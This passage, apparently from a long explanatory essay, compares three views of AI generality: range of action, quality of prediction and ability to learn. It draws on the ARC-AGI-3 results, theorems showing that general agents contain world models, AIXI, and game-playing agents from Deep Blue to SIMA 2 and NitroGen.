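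Measuring adaptation by speed also requires a choice between counting time and counting experience. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours, but it played far more games in that time than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet's formula would lower its score to the extent that it needed those games to learn, while a measure of elapsed time would not.

### Is generality all or nothing?

Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, but *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay, argues that a system either has it or doesn't. Its main analogy is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Some sets of rules for manipulating data have this property, but a set that falls just short can never do certain computations, however long it runs. The essay claims that human thought is similar because people can form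 a concept of any system that mathematics can describe, using pen and paper if it is too big to hold in mind.

According to the essay, language models only appear to have this ability. A model that reads that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although it has probably never seen that name. The essay attributes this to a ready-made procedure for variables, acquired in training, with a blank for the name. Similar procedures at higher levels of abstraction would let the model handle almost any prompt, but it couldn't build a new kind of procedure.

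In the discussion below the essay, a critic points out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is very low. Some extremely simple systems pass it, and ordinary computers passed it decades ago without becoming able to understand new subjects. Systems then improve through more memory and through better programs and knowledge, which accumulate gradually. The critic thinks humans pulled ahead of other animals this way, by using language to pool what they had learned.

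The essay's author replied that a general mind must also be able to plan with any new concept as soon as it has formed it. If somebody erased your memory of noughts and crosses, told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game, even in your head. The author thinks other animals need to experience a thing to learn how to deal with it, while humans can learn from a description.

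The critic answered that animals may plan in basically the same way but lack the language to understand the description. The author thought that language requires the special ability, which would make the two explanations the same. The discussion ended there because both explanations fit the fact that humans have language and culture and other animals mostly don't.

A gradual rise in scores wouldn't settle the matter either, because a new mechanism could appear suddenly but improve performance slowly. The essay says that a system could have the crucial mechanism but give it so few resources that the system still relied mostly on stored procedures, and that nobody could reliably tell such a system from an advanced one without the mechanism by observing its behaviour. This makes the all-or-nothing claim hard to refute, but also hard to support with behavioural evidence. The degree view has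 the practical advantage that one can test how many new tasks a system learns, and how quickly.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is an attempt at such a test. It belongs to a series of benchmarks that began with Chollet's 2019 paper. The player gets unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this requires turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen, choosing a goal with little feedback, and correcting a plan as new information comes in.

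The score depends on how efficiently the player uses actions compared with people. A program that presses buttons at random until it wins will therefore do badly, and a score of 60% doesn't mean that a system finished 60% of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Scores rose quickly over the next six months, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

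| Date (2026) | System | Games | Harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Official test | No custom software | below 1% | – |
| July | Tycho | Public demo | Custom-built | 100% (unverified) | $2,986 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, max reasoning effort | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $19,000 |

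The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse more of its earlier work. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because the Provider Adapter relies on features that the model's own developer designed. The two Astra runs also used different settings, but the run with better memory scored higher with less reasoning effort and lower cost. A poor score can therefore reflect forgetting rather than an inability to work out the rules.

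Custom software has the opposite problem, because it can contain what its programmers learned about the games. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met "developer-aware generalisation", and by that standard the 97.1% is very weak evidence of generality. Tycho, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, has a more interesting design. It can have a program built to simulate the game, test that program against what happens, and plan with it. But its perfect score comes from public games that its designers could study.

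GPT-6 Astra's results are much stronger evidence of learning, because they come from games outside the public set. They also count against the 2023 essay's claim that language models can learn to navigate only a closed range of environments. A defender of the essay could say that the games are close to others in the training data. Developers could also have trained a model on thousands of imitations once they knew what kind of game to expect, which would be one of the two ways Chollet describes of raising a system's skill without improving its ability to learn. The scores alone can't rule out either possibility. Unfamiliar games are also only one kind of task, so success at them doesn't show that a system could learn to nurse a patient or repair a roof.

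The games are turn-based and don't change while the player thinks, so a model loses no points for reasoning for ten minutes before each move. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry that uses this time to write and run Python code, treating each game as an interactive coding problem. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn by acting, but not whether it can do so in real time.

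It also tests only learning that lasts for the length of a game. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps its notes throughout one environment. To find out whether a language model retains what it learned after the game ends, a tester would have to have it play the same game later without the notes.

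## How prediction and competent action depend on each other

Someone who works out an unfamiliar game can predict what each button does and can win, and the first ability seems to explain the second. If competent action always required a good world model, and a good world model always produced competent action, then measuring generality by actions or by predictions would rank systems the same way. Both conditions are partly true, and theorists have studied the first for longer.

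### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator, which is anything that responds to events in a system so as to keep the outcome steady. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at pheasants. The birds come from different angles, so the hunter's aim has to vary with them if every shot is to hit. They measure the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes:

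$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log_2 p(z_k)$$

Here $p(z_k)$ is the probability of outcome $z_k$. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy.

Suppose a heating system faces cold, mild and hot weather equally often, and it can heat, cool or do nothing. If it heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather and does nothing in mild weather, the room is always comfortable and the entropy of the outcome is 0. If it tosses a coin in mild weather to decide whether to heat, the room is too warm one time in six and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

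The proof generalises this example. If an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two different ways, both responses must lead to the same outcome. Otherwise the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring the response with the more common outcome. It can therefore drop one of the two without changing the outcome. Doing this for every event leaves exactly one response to each, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model of the system.

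Most people would call this mapping a policy. The rule "heat when it's cold, do nothing when it's mild, cool when it's hot" doesn't predict anything. The mapping can even be constant, since the simplest optimal regulator for a perfectly insulated house does nothing, whatever the weather. A broken heater that holds a room at 50 degrees also counts as optimal, because entropy measures how steady the outcome is, not whether anyone wants it.

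Critics therefore usually complain that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Building a model normally means reconstructing the values of a system's variables, and the theorem doesn't show that a regulator has to do this. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* describes the main result as correct but trivial. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, though these are needlessly complex.

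Wentworth also offers a repair, in which an information bottleneck forces the regulator to build a real internal model. Suppose a visitor can take away only one page of notes about a building and must later answer any of a thousand questions about it. The page can't hold every answer, so the visitor would probably do best to draw a floor plan.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take a different approach, showing that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as if it had a model. This covers many more systems, but the model may then exist only in the observer's description.

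### A theorem about agents with many goals

A regulator with a single aim can rely on a list of responses, but such a list becomes less practical as the number of aims grows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a policy that encodes an accurate model of its environment.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. This probability doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier, and it never changes. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities whose error is bounded.

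A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined in a sequence, whose depth is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of such a goal is that of its longest alternative, so it is 6 if the repair takes six operations and the other alternative takes fewer steps.

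The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible policy succeeds})$$

This must hold for every goal up to some depth $n$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training, but they do assume that its policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

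### Reading the probabilities off the agent's choices

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then shuts again. An experimenter wants to learn that figure from the robot's choices alone, so she offers it two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm and then open the door at most $k$ times in 10 pushes, or raise its right arm and then open it more than $k$ times. The robot can't change the door's odds, so it should choose the more likely result, and the arm it raises shows which one it chose.

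| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Arm that a perfect agent raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The experimenter increases $k$ until the robot switches arms. A perfect agent switches at 7, so she estimates the probability as 7/10. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot can choose a result only half as likely as the other, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving her an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8.

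Each attempt has two sub-goals, which are to push the door and to get the required result. Raising an arm adds one more, so 10 attempts make a goal of depth 21. If the true probability is $p$ and the goal depth is $n$, the paper gives this limit on the error of the estimate:

$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with $n = 21$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the numerator is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 and the denominator is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The square root of 0.42 / 10 = 0.042 is about 0.205, which fits the range from 0.6 to 0.8.

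| Goal depth | $\delta$ | Largest error for the door |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.5 | 0.205 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.153 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| 201 | 0.9 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.9 | 0.046 |

The last row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible policy. If it meets this standard on goals of depth 2,001, its policy still encodes the door's probability to within 0.05. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, an agent with $n = 201$ and $\delta = 0.1$ can be off by 0.0033, which is more than three times the true probability, so it could treat the event as impossible.

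Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000.

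However, the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so its success shows that an outsider can recover an agent's model from its behaviour. This is not evidence that an agent without an explicit model will acquire one.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve on its next step, even though its policy implies no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. Similarly, a commuter who knows that the train is always faster than the bus can choose correctly without knowing how long either takes.

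The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. A table of tide times contains enough information to work out how long the moon takes to orbit the earth, but a sailor can follow the table without knowing that the moon affects the tides. Similarly, the transition probabilities might be recoverable from a policy without playing any separate role in how the agent chooses.

The model may also leave out some causes. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. A robot could achieve every goal involving the two without knowing whether the fan draws its power through the lamp, but it would need to know this if the bulb burned out. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

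Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it always sees the true state. Randomness makes the agent's choices less informative. In the door example, the chances of the two results add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose an arm succeeds half the time. That is at least half as often as the best policy, but the robot's choices give no information about the door. The extended theorem therefore requires $\delta$ below 0.5, and its bound is looser. With 100 pushes and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest error for the door rises from about 0.048 to 0.074.

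Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. For example, the experimenter could ask the robot either to open the door ten times in a row or to fail three times in a row. The chances are 0.0282 and 0.0270, so a perfect agent chooses the ten openings. If she asks for eleven openings instead, the chance of that falls to 0.0198 and the agent chooses the three failures. From these two choices, she can infer that each attempt to open the door succeeds with a probability between about 0.698 and 0.712.

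The result about hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door often enough, and it can achieve a goal without knowing it. Only its first decision matters, when it has to judge which outcome is more likely.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem depends on how the goals are defined. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about that world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. These are serious limits on applying it to animals and robots, which see only part of their surroundings and often have to act quickly.

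### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations.

For example, a small wheeled robot can steer towards a lamp using a light sensor on each side, with each sensor driving the wheel on the opposite side. If the lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light and the right wheel turns faster, which turns the robot left. If someone moves the lamp, the robot follows it, and an internal map showing the lamp's old position would only hinder it.

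The theorem doesn't apply to this robot, which has one goal and responds only to the light reaching it now. So the theorem doesn't refute Brooks's argument for creatures with few goals or only immediate ones. His argument may cover much competent behaviour, since a creature that has to do the right thing at each moment might never need to compare long-term plans.

The theorem is a much better reply to the claim that *all* intelligent behaviour could work this way. An agent can see where the door is, but it can't see what would happen if it pushed the door ten times. The robot has to raise an arm before the first push, so its policy must already contain some information about the likely results. The theorem depends only on competence, so that information could come from training, memory or, in an animal, evolution.

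Still, Brooks was arguing against explicit representations, and a policy can encode the consequences of actions without them. In the original theorem, the agent also sees the full state at every step, so it never has to remember or reconstruct its surroundings. It can observe the present directly instead of modeling it, as Brooks recommended. The theorem therefore shows that a general agent needs knowledge of consequences, but not how the agent stores and uses that knowledge.

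### AIXI

It is less clear that a good world model gives competent action. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, without any more data about the environment. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI shows what this would involve, because it combines Solomonoff induction with an exhaustive search through possible futures:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-|q|}$$

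The final sum computes the prediction. It works like Solomonoff induction, except that each program $q$, run on the reference computer $U$, must produce AIXI's observations $e_{1:m}$ in response to its actions $a_{1:m}$. The observations include rewards, and $m$ is the last step. The rest of the formula is the search. At each step $t$, AIXI averages over what it might observe and chooses the action with the highest expected total of the rewards $r_t$ to $r_m$, assuming it will also choose well at every later step.

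Suppose AIXI has two buttons and only two programs fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. In both, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button gives 0 in the 10-bit program and 3 in the 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If AIXI has one press remaining, the expected reward is 1 for the left button and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so it presses left.

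With three presses left, AIXI should start with the right button. There is a 0.2 chance that the button gives a reward of 3, in which case AIXI can press it every time and collect 9. Otherwise it gets nothing from the first press and a total of 2 from pressing the left button twice. The expected total is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, compared with 3 for pressing left every time. AIXI therefore experiments when doing so raises its expected total reward, without a separate instruction to explore.

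In principle, then, a good enough predictor becomes a competent agent once it has a goal, an interface and a complete search. But the search is enormous, and AIXI assumes that the environment doesn't change until the search is finished.

### The cost of planning

In practice, even a perfect model can be useless if the search takes too long. A robot that can go left, right or straight on at each step has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible plans for the next 10 steps. Even if its model predicts the result of every action exactly, checking all the plans at 1 millisecond each takes about 59 seconds. If the robot has to move within 0.1 seconds, it can check only 100 plans, which is enough for all 81 plans of 4 steps but not for the 243 plans of 5.

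| Steps ahead | Possible plans | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 0.08 seconds |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24 seconds |
| 10 | 59,049 | 59 seconds |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | about 4 hours |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | about 40 days |

Imagine that the robot comes to a fork in a burning building. The left corridor leads to a locked door six steps away, and the right one leads outside. The robot's model includes the locked door, but the robot searches only four steps ahead, so both corridors look equally good. A much simpler robot with the rule "turn right at the fork" would escape, even if it couldn't predict anything else about the building.

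A computer a thousand times faster could check 100,000 plans before the deadline, but this would extend the search only from 4 steps to 10. Uncertainty makes the search much larger. If every action has two possible results, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, possible sequences of actions and results over 10 steps, and checking them at the original speed would take almost 17 hours.

Real planners can avoid most of this work by discarding poor plans early or reusing parts of earlier ones. Zhu describes another option, letting a policy practise on simulated experience from the world model before it has to act. The robot in the burning building could have rehearsed its escape the day before and stored the rule about turning right. These methods can make a good model useful in real time, but they depend on more than the quality of its predictions, such as a good way to choose which plans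 to check or enough time to prepare.

Small prediction errors also accumulate over long plans. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts 10 steps in a row correctly about 90% of the time but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. An agent can recover by looking again and making a new plan if it has time.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat prediction and action as two parts of intelligence. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have very little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes. The stock market does some prediction, because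 today's price for a company is a decent guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish steers games towards positions in which it has won.

One reason to distinguish prediction from steering is that equally competent systems can steer towards different destinations. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, ending up with a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him. An observer who doesn't know what they wanted can't tell which of them steered well. The distinction also matters to engineers, because more data and computing power will often correct a system's predictions but won't automatically make it steer towards the destination its developers intended.

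Their second reason is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it implies that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or acts as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which expresses how much it values each outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the inefficient case with Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, letting a failure of steering change its prediction about the taste. If a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for very little and the fox refuses, the fox has been inefficient either way. If it wanted the grapes, it should have accepted, and if it didn't want them, it wasted energy by jumping.

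This reason is weaker than the first, because a description in terms of beliefs and values may not reveal what a system knows. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. Their own theorem avoids this problem by recovering the environment's actual probabilities, but it applies only to agents that succeed at difficult goals.

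Nor do separate kinds of work require separate parts. Zhu shows how a single predictor can cover both. If $h$ is what has happened so far, $a$ is the next action and $o$ is the next observation, then

$$p(a, o \mid h) = p(a \mid h)\;p(o \mid h, a)$$

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model, so a network that learns to predict whole records of behaviour learns something about both. But the policy it learns predicts what the agents in those records would do. If they were bad drivers, an excellent predictor would learn to drive badly. To drive well, the system would have to steer, which means choosing actions for their results.

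The distinction helps explain why breadth of prediction and breadth of action are not interchangeable. Wide competence over long-term goals is good evidence of wide predictive knowledge, at least under conditions like those of the 2025 theorem. The reverse inference is much weaker, because a system may lack the time, interface or goals to use what it knows. The regret bound also offers a way to grade how well an agent pursues goals without judging the goals themselves, since the tester sets each goal and compares the agent with the best possible policy, though someone still has to decide which goals to set.

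Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a powerful predictor could avoid steering altogether. A predictor has to plan experiments and choose which thoughts to think and in what order, and they count both as steering. For example, a forecaster with a deadline can't run every simulation, so the quality of the forecast depends partly on which ones the forecaster chooses.

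## Game-playing systems

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict exactly what position would follow a move because its engineers had given it the rules of chess. AlphaGo's designers likewise gave it the rules of Go. Both programs were still narrow. As Arbital points out, superhuman chess programs can't play Go, and AlphaGo can't drive a car.

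These programs are counterexamples to the simplest version of the prediction view, which equates generality with accurate predictions. Their models were arguably incomplete, because the rules of a game don't determine which move the opponent will choose. But predicting the opponent's moves would not have made the programs general, since a chess program that predicted every one of Kasparov's moves would still have no model of shogi.

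Judging generality by prediction therefore requires considering how much of the world a model covers, which should be measured by the number of kinds of situation rather than the number of situations. AlphaGo's model covered all of Go's roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions, but these are all arrangements of black and white stones on a grid, so a few rules are enough to predict what follows from any move.

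### Real time without breadth

Two systems from 2019 pose a similar problem for the view that generality is range of action. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight at the same time. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five. A table in *Lumine* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) lists both systems as acting in real time, in matches that take people about 15 minutes in StarCraft II and 45 in Dota 2. Both systems played under limits on how fast they could act, which made it harder to win simply by clicking faster than people.

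The agents that played StarCraft II and Dota 2 were still narrow. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, couldn't play Dota 2. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) also calls these agents narrow, and adds that they are costly to train and depend on specialised simulators that most games lack.

AlphaStar was narrow, but counting the outcomes it could produce doesn't explain why. Suppose an agent commands 100 soldiers, can send each to any of 1,000 places, and can see where they all end up. It can produce $1{,}000^{100}$ arrangements, so its empowerment is about 1,000 bits. That is a very large range of outcomes by this measure, but they are all arrangements of soldiers on a map.

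Defenders of the action view can reply that their argument was about acting in real time in the physical world, not about real time alone. They then have to justify calling a mouse general mostly by the size and variety of its world.

### General methods and general systems

AlphaZero used the same training method for chess, shogi and Go, but produced a separate network for each game. Its generality was therefore in the method's ability to learn rather than in any one network's range of action.

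MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, made the method more general by learning a model of each game instead of starting from the rules. DreamerV3 handles a much wider variety of tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) notes that it uses a single training configuration for more than 150 tasks, so nobody has to adjust the settings for each one. But it learns a separate world model and policy for every task, so each trained agent is narrow even though the method is general.

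Trained networks can be narrow even within a single game. Luo and colleagues report that networks trained on an Atari game could fail when researchers switched it to a different mode. They also describe Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments that generates new levels automatically. Networks did worse on new Procgen levels than on the ones they had practised.

Some programs can play many games without any training. In General Game Playing research, a program receives a formal description of a game's rules and works out how to play from that. Such a program is general, but only across games whose rules someone has written in the right format.

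A general method can also produce game-playing programs by writing their code instead of training them. In *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote Python programs to play web games, one program per game. Each program reads facts such as the positions of visible objects and plays in real time without consulting a language model. These programs recorded 22 times as many steps per hour as a model that looked at screenshots and chose each action. Each program plays only its own game, as Deep Blue played only chess, but the agent can write programs for other games.

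Each network DreamerV3 produces acts in and models only one task, so there is little reason to call DreamerV3 general if generality means range of action or quality of prediction. If generality means ability to learn, the method can be called general because it acquires skills in many domains, though Chollet's measure would also account for how much experience it needs.

### One network for many games

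In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single network, with the same parameters, to perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling a robot arm and holding a conversation. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, also from 2022, learned to play 41 Atari games and was then trained further on five games held back from its initial training.

In these systems, the trained network itself can play many games, but it might still fail at a new one. Tests on games the network hasn't practised are therefore more informative about its generality than the number of games it trained on.

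| System | Games in training | Interface | Does the game keep running while it decides? | Result on games it had not practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS (2025) | over 500 | screen, keyboard and mouse | no, in the web games | beat first-time human players in 2 of 4 web games |
| Lumine (2025) | 1 | screen, keyboard and mouse | yes | finished the five-hour first chapter of another game |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | 10 virtual worlds, including 7 commercial games | screen, keyboard and mouse | apparently yes | completed 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task |
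| NitroGen (2026) | over 1,000 | screen and gamepad | no | after further training, did 10% better on average than a new network |
| Game2Player-9B (2026) | 518 | screen, keyboard and mouse | no | 31.2% average progress, up from 14.3% before game training |

Judging by the number of games, NitroGen looks a thousand times broader than Lumine. Magne and colleagues trained it on 40,000 hours of videos in which players displayed their gamepad inputs on screen, so a program could recover which buttons they pressed. Without further training, the network had some success in various 2D and 3D games. To test transfer, they left a game out of the training data, then gave the trained network and a new one the same limited practice on that game and compared them.

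NitroGen's average advantage of 10% is relative, so if the new network completed 40% of its tasks, NitroGen would complete 44%. The advantage reached 52% for some kinds of task when practice data were scarce. The comparison covered only two games, and both networks trained on the new game first, so the result shows that NitroGen's earlier training helped it learn a new game, not that it could already play one.

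Lumine was trained on a single game, the open-world adventure Genshin Impact, but could play others without further training. Its developers started with a model that could already process images and text, then trained it on 1,731 hours of human play, followed by smaller sets of instructions and written reasoning. Lumine went on to complete a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. Both are anime-style role-playing games like Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same company, so these results are better evidence of an ability to play similar games than of an ability to play games in general.

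Lumine is also the clearest example here of a broad system that acts in real time. It processes the screen five times a second and produces 30 keyboard and mouse actions a second. It writes out its reasoning only when it determines that this is needed. Its developers had to cut its delay by a factor of about 25 for it to run in real time.

Most of the other systems avoid having to play in real time. Jiang and colleagues pause the game while the model chooses an action, and NitroGen's software advances the game's clock one frame at a time. A footnote in *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) explains that the researchers paused the web games because the model was too slow. Luo and colleagues cite a measurement for Gamer, a newer agent that uses a keyboard and mouse. When four sets of test games kept running instead of pausing, its average score fell by 4.4 points to 29.5. Someone who considers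 real-time play essential to generality would therefore give much less weight to scores from paused games.

### What carries over to a new game

A generalist agent could do well on unfamiliar games largely because it has learned conventions that experienced human players also rely on, such as the W key walking forward and a red bar showing health. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 120 training set-ups that supports this explanation. Skill with the interface carried over widely, but knowledge of particular worlds mostly didn't. Training on a greater variety of worlds improved performance in related worlds but helped little in dissimilar ones.

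Training on other games can still greatly improve an agent's performance in a game it has already practised. In *Game-TARS*, the agent had practised Minecraft, and adding data from other games raised its success rate there from 42% to 65%. Adding images, text and records of other computer work raised it to 72%.

Jiang and colleagues held out 50 games, with 287 tasks between them. Training on the other 518 raised their model's average progress on the held-out games from 14.3% to 31.2%. On GameWorld, a separate set of 34 browser games, its progress rose from 30.0% to 53.1%. Progress includes partial credit for reaching milestones, so these figures are not the share of tasks completed. The gains suggest that the model learned something it could use in other web games, although it still made less than a third of the possible progress on the held-out games.

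SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D worlds, is built on the language model Gemini, which helps it play unfamiliar games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a test in The Gunk, a game in which the player clears slime with a suction tool that none of the training games had. When the words "absorb" and "hold" appeared on the screen, the agent inferred that it should hold down the mouse button. It didn't need to learn a new skill, because it could already interpret the words and hold a button.

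Gemini's knowledge makes it harder to say which games are new to SIMA 2. SIMA 2 had never practised Minecraft, but Gemini had learned about the game from what people have written and shown of it. ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, is a better test because people had had less time to produce material about it. SIMA 1 could do little in ASKA beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. SIMA 2's success rate there was more than 10 percentage points higher.

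First-time human players succeeded at about 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team conclude that their agent's first attempts are approaching the level of a human newcomer, but they warn against a direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly.

### Where the three views disagree

The finished Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaStar systems are narrow under all three views, provided the action and prediction views require breadth. The views differ on NitroGen. If range of action means the variety of results a system can bring about in games, NitroGen is broader than any network DreamerV3 has produced. Judging it by prediction is harder, because its developers trained it to predict which buttons a player would press, not what would happen afterwards. It also takes no instructions, so a tester can't give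 it a series of goals and infer a world model from its choices, as Richens and colleagues' theorem requires.

NitroGen looks much less impressive when judged by its ability to learn. It receives only one frame at a time, so it can't use what happened a minute ago to correct a mistake about the rules. It can improve at a new game if its developers train it further, which makes it a useful starting point for learning. DreamerV3 starts each task untrained, but the method includes the process of learning the skill.

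The views also differ on what game training did to the Gemini model inside SIMA 2. Before training, the model succeeded at only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training worlds, and a larger version at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their instructions. Training brought SIMA 2 close to the level of experienced players, but it lowered the model's scores by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test.

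The training made the model more general if generality means range of action, since the model could now reach many goals that it couldn't before. If generality means quality of prediction, the model may have become slightly less general, assuming the three tests fairly represent how much it can predict. They may not, because the same training could have improved its predictions of what happens when a player presses a key, which none of the tests covers.

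A later experiment matters more if generality means the ability to learn. In it, SIMA 2 improved at the game ASKA without new human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored recordings of the attempts from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained the agent on these scored attempts and repeated the process. The agent at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played the game for several hours.

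Gemini's scores could be too generous, but the agent also got much further in the game, building a shelter within an hour. The ability to learn belongs to the whole system of agent, task-setter, judge and training software. Without the other parts, the agent would learn nothing beyond what it could keep in its short memory.

People learned much faster than the agent. The SIMA Team compared it only with people's first attempts because a person can learn a game's mechanics within two or three tasks and is then no longer a beginner. An agent could therefore match a newcomer on the first task and be far behind by the fourth. Someone who defines generality by range of action could rank the two as equals based on the first task, while someone who defines it by ability to learn would rank the person well ahead.

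## Animals

A person can master a new game within a few attempts using a brain that evolved long before games existed and has much in common with other animals' brains. People who treat generality and intelligence as separate axes often conclude that most animals are highly general but not very intelligent. They argue that animals have had to compete and survive in varied, noisy and changing surroundings for several hundred million years. Narrow specialists would have died out when conditions changed, so most animals alive today should be generalists.

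### Generalists and specialists

Evolution produces many specialists as well as generalists. Koalas, for example, eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves. Specialists may die out more often than generalists, but new ones keep evolving, so there can be many of them at any given time.

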